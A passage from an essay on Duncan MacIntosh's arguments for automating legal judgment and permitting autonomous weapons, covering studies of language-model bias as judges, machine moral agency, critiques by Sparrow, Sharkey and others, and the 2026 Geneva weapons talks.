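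MacIntosh expects critics to say that machines can follow rules but cannot find the right ones, so they would only enforce some country's conception of morality. He replies that there are also rules for finding rules. A constitution limits what a legislature may enact, and moral philosophy has only a few serious candidates for a basic principle, such as respecting natural rights, maximizing happiness or keeping mutually beneficial agreements. He says these principles mostly lead to the same conclusions about what to do, and hopes a single theory will eventually unify them. But a machine would need the most guidance where they conflict, for example when violating one person's rights would save several others.

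He also suggests that where nobody can state the rules, a machine could learn by copying people's moral reflexes. This is closer to how current AI systems learn, but it weakens the claim that machines will be unbiased, because a machine that copies people may copy their biases.

### How impartial are AI judges?

Research on human judges largely supports MacIntosh's low opinion of their impartiality. *Man and machine* (2026), a review, lists studies of bias against outsiders, hindsight bias and judges' tendency to stay close to a number they have just heard. It also cites extreme differences between judges in asylum and immigration cases, even where courts assign the cases at random. The evidence that judges tire is less certain. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a finding that judges granted parole less often as a session went on and more often again after a meal, but also a reply that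 the analysis had overlooked other factors.

Recent tests have used large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, an experiment that 31 US federal judges had already taken part in. The experimenters varied how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern.

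Language models also vary less than judges when sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found this by comparing GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences were closer to the judges' average than the individual judges' sentences were, but that average includes any bias the judges share.

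In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested language models directly for bias. They made 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese court documents by changing details that should make no legal difference, such as the defendant's sex or the level of the court. Even at the models' least random setting, these changes altered the output for more than 15% of documents on average, and 14 of 15 models showed significant bias overall. Where sex or household registration affected the output, the models were generally more lenient to women and harsher to people from rural households, as earlier studies had found human judges to be.

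The models that predicted the real sentences more accurately were also more biased, apparently because they had learned the courts' prejudices along with their sentencing habits. This counts against MacIntosh's suggestion that machines could learn morality by copying us. Most of the models were small or medium-sized, though Hu and colleagues found that neither size nor release date significantly affected bias.

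Newer models may be less prone to some biases. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, found that people, GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.2 all gave higher ratings of guilt when the incriminating evidence came last, though the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. Stein et al. (2026) conclude that language models are not yet fit for judges' chambers, partly because the results their supporters report are brittle and often arbitrary. If a small change in a question can change the answer, whoever writes the question has some influence over the ruling.

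MacIntosh's ideal legal machine would also depart from the law when it should. The evidence on this point is less favorable to him. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The humans balanced the legal rules against the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

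Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes Posner and Saran's view that human judges' ability to depart from rules that produce bad results is a strength. This strength is hard to separate from the weakness that worries MacIntosh, since judges who can depart from a rule for a good reason can also do so because a defendant is likeable.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a large trial in working courts that left the decisions to human judges. The trial randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. One group received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT, another received the assistant and training in how to use it, and the third received neither. A district with a typical share of judges who had both the assistant and the training resolved 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. But the judges' writing showed little sign of change in gender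 or religious bias. An AI adviser can evidently make officials faster without making them more impartial.

MacIntosh also claimed in 2016 that perception is harder to automate than legal judgment. He observed that a program could calculate a tax bill but had great difficulty recognizing a signature on a check. He thought a machine general would likewise be easier to build than a machine soldier, because the soldier would have to recognize objects in the real world.

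Some later evidence supports MacIntosh. The University of Chicago Law School reports that Posner and his collaborators asked human judges and AI models which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. But such tests supply the facts in writing, whereas a real court has to establish them. General-purpose models can now help establish facts too, since they can read handwriting and describe photographs.

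Schieman (2024), of the US Military Academy, denies in *LAWS and the Law* that following the law is the easy part. Schieman argues that the laws of war contain very different kinds of rules, that the meaning of their terms varies, and that applying them can require reasoning about the whole situation. MacIntosh's claim therefore fits tax law better than it fits decisions about whether an attack would cause excessive harm.

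### Machines that rule and machines that vote

Since law sometimes requires moral judgment, MacIntosh asks what a machine would need to be a full moral agent. A moral agent is a being that others can hold to moral duties, and a moral patient is a being that others owe moral duties to. A newborn is a patient but not yet an agent.

MacIntosh follows Immanuel Kant in connecting both ideas with having ends, or goals. A moral agent chooses only ends that she could pursue under laws that everyone could follow without contradiction. Other people's ends give her reasons too, because those ends matter to them. A machine would be a full moral agent if it met four conditions:

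1. It can make choices because they are arguably the right ones.
2. It can justify its choices and respond to arguments against them.
3. It can learn morally from other agents and from its own experience.
4. It is itself a moral patient, with a disposition to have ends.

Until a machine can genuinely choose its own ends, its makers or the people who deploy it remain accountable for what it does. The judge-machine chooses at random, so it would not qualify as an agent. Language models readily produce justifications, but Posner doubts that the reasons they give are what led to their decisions.

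MacIntosh is less certain whether a moral agent needs feelings. He first suggests that it might be enough for a machine to become less likely to pursue an end the more that end would interfere with other agents' ends. But he then imagines a machine that sets and defends its own ends and respects everyone else's, yet cannot suffer if it fails. Nobody, including the machine, would care if it failed. He concludes that such a machine is only property and that nobody has to make room for its ends, and he doubts that it could be a full moral agent.

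He says that, strangely, such a machine might be fit to rule us but not to vote with us. People could tell it their ends and ask which rules would best help everyone achieve them, and it might answer better than any human legislator. But the machine has no interests, and voting is supposed to add up what people want, for themselves as well as for others.

This fits awkwardly with MacIntosh's case for automating law. He says a machine should be free to choose its own behavior only when it can do the right things for the right reasons, and that only a full moral agent can do this. If full moral agency requires feelings, an unfeeling machine judge should not have that freedom. He could reply that a machine with one well-defined job isn't choosing its own behavior in the relevant sense, but parking enforcement is closer to a well-defined job than a criminal trial is.

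Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues took a different view in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), arguing that either consciousness or a sufficiently robust capacity to set and pursue goals might be enough to make a being a moral patient. They saw a realistic possibility that some AI systems would soon have one or the other. If they are right about goals, people might have moral duties to MacIntosh's machine even though it feels nothing.

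MacIntosh himself argued in 1993 that it can be rational to satisfy a preference without ever feeling the benefit, as when someone buys life insurance. He can reply that the buyer at least cares when buying it, while the machine never cares. But someone who thinks goals are enough will ask why caring has to be a feeling, if the machine already pursues its end and can defend it.

Giving machines feelings would settle whether they had interests, but they could then have rights to vote and to consume resources. If manufacturers made enough of them, the machines could outvote everyone else. MacIntosh says it would also be wrong to create beings that could feel but had no way of feeling good. He admits that all this might cancel his original reason for automating law, because more objective courts might not justify creating so many new stakeholders.

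Machines that really followed Kant's rules would choose only ends compatible with everyone else's. Following Gauthier, MacIntosh argues that cooperating with them would then be sure to produce a surplus that humans and machines could share to their mutual advantage. He makes an exception for absolute scarcity, where one side can gain only if the other loses. But if manufacturers could copy these machines freely, the machines' demand for land and electricity might create that scarcity.

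## The argument that a human need not make the last decision to kill

In *Fire and Forget*, MacIntosh (2021) argues that it is often right to launch an autonomous weapon and then leave it alone. The title is a military term for a missile that needs no guidance after launch, and MacIntosh applies it to autonomous weapons in general.

### The case for a human decision

Many critics of autonomous weapons call for meaningful human control over lethal force. They want a human to apply the rules of distinction, necessity and proportionality up to the moment of killing. A weapon with a human "in the loop" cannot attack until someone approves that particular attack, while one with a human "on the loop" attacks unless someone vetoes it.

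The law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell argued in 2014 that the moment before impact is the last chance to reconsider, and that leaving that decision to a machine abdicates moral and legal responsibility for the death. MacIntosh compares this last chance to the final phone call to a governor who could still stop an execution. Peter Asaro argued in 2016 that the law includes a duty to respect public morality, even where nobody has yet written it down, and that the public expects humans to control weapons. He also suspected that if a person must be killed, her dignity requires that a human do it. MacIntosh names another opponent, Christof Heyns, who reported to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 as special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions.

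### Control by morality

MacIntosh finds these views plausible at first, but thinks that nobody has argued for them in depth. He argues that we would choose a good robot that would kill only someone who deserves it over a bad person who would kill someone who doesn't. He concludes that what matters is "meaningful moral control", by which he means that the right thing happens, whoever or whatever brings it about.

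The example assumes that we know the robot is good. An army would need evidence of that, and a human who can stop an attack is one safeguard in case the robot is not good. So even if human control has no value of its own, it could still be the best available means to moral control.

MacIntosh then separates three questions. When a weapon is about to kill, should anyone reconsider the attack? If so, should the attack go ahead? And should a human or the machine decide? Always having a human reconsider might prevent mistakes, but it can also have downsides, as an invented example shows.

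Suppose an army plans 100 strikes, of which 92 are rightful and 8 wrongful. A human reviews each one just before impact. The reviewers stop 5 of the wrongful strikes, but through squeamishness or confusion they also stop 20 of the rightful ones. Review is then worth having only if the harm done by a wrongful strike is more than four times the loss when a rightful one doesn't happen.

Many people would say it does, especially if the army could try again the next day. They might hesitate if each rightful strike would have prevented a massacre. The same method can be used to decide who should review strikes. If a machine stopped 4 of the wrongful strikes and only 5 of the rightful ones, a human reviewer would be better only if *w* were more than 15*r*. MacIntosh's argument therefore depends on error rates and moral weights, and he gives no estimates of either.

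In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to this kind of arithmetic. An army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse itself by saying that other armies kill three. Sparrow thinks we can fairly expect soldiers to comply perfectly with the law, even if they seldom do, because they are free to comply. This is a reason not to deploy a machine that will predictably kill civilians unlawfully. But it is also a reason not to send frightened, badly trained soldiers into a city, because their commander can predict that they will do the same.

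MacIntosh also assumes that whoever deploys the weapon is rational, has morally approvable goals and takes the law of war into account, but an international rule has to cover less scrupulous armies too. In the invented example, such an army might plan 40 wrongful strikes out of 100. At the same error rates, review would stop 25 of them and about 13 rightful ones, so it would be worth having even if allowing a wrongful strike were no worse than stopping a rightful one.

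The assumption fails in some real attacks. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The operators had no control over the drones, which used AI to find fuel canisters near a petrol station. One went off course and killed three civilians who were running for shelter. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians, and says that treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime. Interviewed in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow doubted that the drone was fully autonomous, because people had chosen both the kind of target and the petrol station. Whether or not it was, people made the decision to treat all fuel canisters as targets, and nobody could correct it afterwards.

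### Thirteen cases for leaving a weapon alone

MacIntosh describes thirteen kinds of case in which a human should not reconsider an attack at the last moment.

| Reason | MacIntosh's cases |
|---|---|
| Better judgment earlier | *Planning*: a commander expects confusion or temptation later, so she keeps to the plan she made with a clear head. *Long-term consequences*: the horror of a bombing might tempt her to call it off, though it would save more lives than it cost. |
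| Commitment and deterrence | *Resolute choice*: she benefits from being known as someone who won't reconsider. *Doomsday machines*: only a weapon that nobody can recall will deter the enemy. *Permissible threats of impermissible harms*: she threatens something too terrible to do, because the threat will almost certainly work. |
| Weapons that cannot be recalled | *Unreconsiderable weapons*: nobody can stop a bullet at the skin, and a radio link for recalling a drone could let the enemy take it over. |
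| Sparing the human's conscience | *Protecting the moral self*: killing would traumatize or coarsen the person who did it. *Diffusion of responsibility*: several operators launch drones together, as in a firing squad, and none learns whose drone killed. |
| Chance in place of selection | *Random killing*: throwing a grenade into a room is less bad than choosing which person gets which piece of shrapnel. |
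| Machine learning | *Robot training*: a robot learns to make better moral decisions in battle, and engineers copy what it has learned into others. |
| Precision | A weapon with a metal detector can tell who is armed better than a soldier can. |
| Speed | If the weapon waited for approval, it would kill fewer of the right people and spare fewer of the others. |
| Manpower | An army has too few soldiers to guard a remote power installation. |

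These cases support different conclusions. Speed and precision are reasons to let a machine reconsider the decision to kill, while planning is a reason not to reconsider it at all. A disciplined commander could stick to a decision with an ordinary weapon too. The training case is harder to accept, because the people in that battle bear the risk of the robot's mistakes so that people in later battles can benefit.

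Sparrow wants a ban on autonomous weapons but accepts part of the argument from precision. He thinks these weapons might distinguish targets more reliably than humans do in settings with few civilians, such as submarine warfare or air combat. Even there, he expects them to have trouble recognizing that an enemy has surrendered or is too badly damaged to fight.

MacIntosh also considers an objection based on Martha Nussbaum's work on mercy. Someone may plan a killing because she thinks justice requires it, and then discover, when she has to do it, that justice requires mercy. An autonomous weapon would deprive her of that discovery. MacIntosh answers that she would learn nothing new from some killings, and that she could also learn afterwards, by surveying the scene and talking to witnesses and relatives. Learning afterwards might improve her next decision, but it would come too late to spare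 the people she has killed.

He adds that she should reconsider if she learns that far more people will die than she predicted, but not merely because she feels the compassion she expected to feel. This is reasonable advice if she can still recall the weapon. If she can't, the most she can do with the new information is warn the target, if there is time.

### Resolute choice and the doomsday machine

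In the resolute choice case, a leader threatens an attack unless the enemy meets some demand, and the threat works only if the enemy expects her not to reconsider. If the enemy refuses, she launches the weapon and lets it finish. MacIntosh acknowledges that many people reject this reasoning, because the attack can no longer achieve what the threat was meant to achieve. He answers that the leader has by then revised her preferences and wants to carry out the threat, so she does not want to recall the weapon.

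This fits badly with his assumption that she has morally approvable goals. She had such goals when she made the threat. If she has since replaced them, the attack serves what she wants now, but by her original moral standard it only adds harm. So the case depends on his disputed claim that a rational person may give up any aim, even that of minimizing harm. And if her preferences have changed, she doesn't need an autonomous weapon, because she could be trusted with one she can recall.

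A doomsday machine is more useful to a leader whose preferences have not changed. It retaliates regardless of what she wants by then, so the threat is credible if the enemy knows this. MacIntosh had already argued that arming such a device can be rational even if retaliating is not, and here he suggests that it can also be moral. This version of the argument does not require preference revision, and the machine does something that a human with a change of heart could not.

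The same feature makes a false alarm disastrous. If a weapon is too destructive ever to use lawfully, MacIntosh allows a threat to use it only if accidental or corrupt use is extremely unlikely. He suggests that a very sophisticated AI might control such a weapon more safely than people, who would have to process too much information too quickly. He also points out that many people think nuclear retaliation would be immoral but that the threat of it has prevented world wars. However, someone who switches on a doomsday machine has already done her part in the retaliation and, unlike someone who only threatens it, can't later decide not to act.

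### Sparing the person who would have killed

MacIntosh supposes that sometimes some people must die so that many others can live. A soldier who killed them might suffer crippling trauma, or become so hardened that she was more likely to do wrong later. He counts both as moral harms because they make it harder for her to fulfill her duties to others and herself. He adds that some people in the loop already follow such strict procedures that they have no real power to decide, yet they still carry the guilt.

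A human could decide that someone must die and leave the killing to a machine, or leave both the decision and the killing to the machine. MacIntosh compares the second arrangement to a chain of command. Commanders already let subordinates choose whom to kill and when, partly because nobody could bear to make all those decisions. A machine would have the further advantage of being unharmed by such decisions.

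But a subordinate can refuse an order, and a court can try him if he commits a crime. MacIntosh's earlier work raises another difficulty. In 2016 he said that a machine should choose its own behavior only if it was a full moral agent, and he doubted that a machine without feelings could be one. Here he wants a machine that is "in effect a morally autonomous agent" but has no conscience to trouble it. If a machine needs feelings to be a moral agent, killing might harm it too.

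### Landmines

MacIntosh thinks armies go wrong with landmines by laying them with no plan to deactivate them, although they can predict that this will be necessary when the war ends, if not before. Critics often cite landmines as proof that weapons should not kill without a human decision, but he would accept mines that decayed into something harmless, or that the army could switch off and collect. He also wants them designed or placed to harm only the enemy.

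On this view, a weapon that strikes years after someone deploys it differs only in degree from one that strikes within seconds. Sparrow likewise told Jacobin that it is hard to worry much about modern anti-tank mines, which he said can distinguish a tractor from an armored vehicle. But the delay matters a great deal, because the longer it is, the more likely it is that a road has reopened or a family has moved back.

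### Dignity and respect

Asaro's worry about dignity would remain even if machines made fewer mistakes than people. MacIntosh doubts that death by robot is wrong in itself, but he adds that it could sometimes be right even if it were. Pain is bad in itself, yet someone in a burning building should grab a hot doorknob to get out. He gives four cases:

1. Islamic State fighters are about to overrun your village, and your only defense is an automatic sentry. You would surely activate it.
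2. You are about to be captured and beheaded, and a machine could kill you quickly instead. You would surely prefer the machine. A human killer could take pity on you but won't, while death by machine is more like death in a natural disaster.
3. A murder victim's dignity may require the murderer's death, and perhaps only a robot can reach him.
4. People who do monstrous things may forfeit any right to die at human hands, and a robot would spare decent people from having to execute them.

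He also asks why anyone who would accept water from a drone in the desert should object to being harmed by one.

The sentry case shows at most that other considerations can outweigh dignity. In the second case you choose the machine, but the target of a military attack does not. The two cases about killers assume controversial views about what wrongdoers deserve. The water case involves giving people a drink, which does not require the justification that killing them does.

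Sparrow's argument about respect starts from Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person, with an attitude he could recognize as directed at him. If a machine picks the target, nobody seems to have taken this attitude toward the person who dies. But Sparrow admits that the weapon may be only a tool, in which case the relationship is between the target and the officer who launched it. That officer doesn't know whom she will kill, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates.

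Sparrow therefore turns to the attitude that using the weapon expresses. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for the dead person's humanity. What counts as contempt depends partly on shared understandings, and surveys show widespread hostility to robots that kill. He concludes that using them is disrespectful and that this is enough to justify a ban, though he concedes that the case is weaker than critics of these weapons might like.

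MacIntosh distinguishes what dignity requires from what people believe it requires. He accepts that an army may need to respect an enemy's beliefs about dignity to secure a lasting peace, and that it might even have a duty to respect them. Sparrow holds that shared beliefs partly determine what counts as respect, so public revulsion at autonomous weapons is itself evidence of disrespect. But Sparrow's objection would fade if people got used to the weapons.

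Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, offer an objection that depends less on public opinion. They reply to Sparrow that other weapons that people consider evil in themselves, such as poison gas, cause needless suffering, whereas autonomous weapons need not. In their own account, soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked, but only by opponents who can understand and bear duties in return. A client who lets her accountant see her financial records has not allowed him to send them to another firm. Similarly, a soldier who accepts that enemy soldiers may target him has not allowed them to pass that permission on to a machine.

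This explains why a machine's accuracy might not be enough, but only if the machine, rather than the officer, targets him. If the weapon is only a tool, she has not passed the permission to anyone. Skerker and colleagues also take no position on whether their objection outweighs the lives such weapons might save, so MacIntosh could accept it and still defend some uses.

### Machines that start a war

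Most of MacIntosh's cases could arise in a war that people have already begun. Phillips's doubt about proper authority concerns systems that could begin a war. Phillips imagines such a system working perfectly. It monitors threats around the world, finds that an armed group is about to attack and that diplomacy cannot stop it, and strikes before the government has time to respond, killing only those it has to. Even in this case, Phillips asks who has gone to war.

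One answer is that the state did, because it authorized the system in advance. Phillips thinks MacIntosh can't really give this answer, because he describes such machines as serving the rule of law, not the political will of a nation. Another answer is that a just war doesn't need a proper authority. Phillips sees the appeal of this answer, and finds it hard to imagine a competent machine starting the Iraq War.

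But he also draws on the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji to present a case for keeping the requirement. The people in whose name a state fights should be able to veto the war, and so should the people it claims to help. If the Kuwaitis had objected to the Gulf War, for instance, that would have been good evidence against fighting it. If a machine acts alone, neither group has a chance to object.

This reason for human control does not depend on people being better than machines at choosing targets. A legislature could provide part of the veto in advance by limiting when the system may strike, but it could not foresee every conflict. Phillips leaves open whether states must ban such systems or whether the principles of just war should change instead.

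### The debate with Noel Sharkey

MacIntosh debated Sharkey in Halifax on 21 March 2018, before an audience of 200. According to *Noel Sharkey & Duncan MacIntosh square off over a future with robot weapons* (University of King's College, 2018), MacIntosh recommended using autonomous weapons only on missions suited to their design, such as patrolling a demilitarized zone, fighting in the air or working in contaminated areas. He thought the weapons could save both soldiers and civilians, but he said that dealing with surrendering soldiers, child soldiers and civilians required a "vastly more intelligent machine".

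Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, wanted a total ban. He said that soldiers who aren't sure whether someone is a civilian must assume that he is, that an algorithm can't make this judgment, and that no one can hold a robot accountable. He also warned of software failures and cyberattacks, but his greatest concern was that robots would make war faster and more destructive. He expected other countries to build cheap copies, and the side whose robots lost to go on fighting.

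Both men thought the weapons raised serious moral issues and doubted that existing machines could handle the hardest situations. MacIntosh took this as a reason to restrict the machines' missions and to keep politicians, soldiers and manufacturers talking, but Sharkey called talk "wasted". Sharkey's worry about the pace of war is also a problem for MacIntosh's case-by-case method, because each use could be justified while all of them together made war worse. Elke Schwarz raises a similar concern in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), asking whether present choices are likely to lead to a more violent future.

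### The talks in Geneva

International talks had produced no binding rules by late 2026. A review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries, ended in Geneva on 21 November. Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

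In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, written for the advocacy group Lex International, Løvold (2026) describes the last night of the talks. At about two in the morning, the draft would have committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia refused, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites a Politico report that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

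Government experts are to report back in 2028, when any member will still be able to block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).
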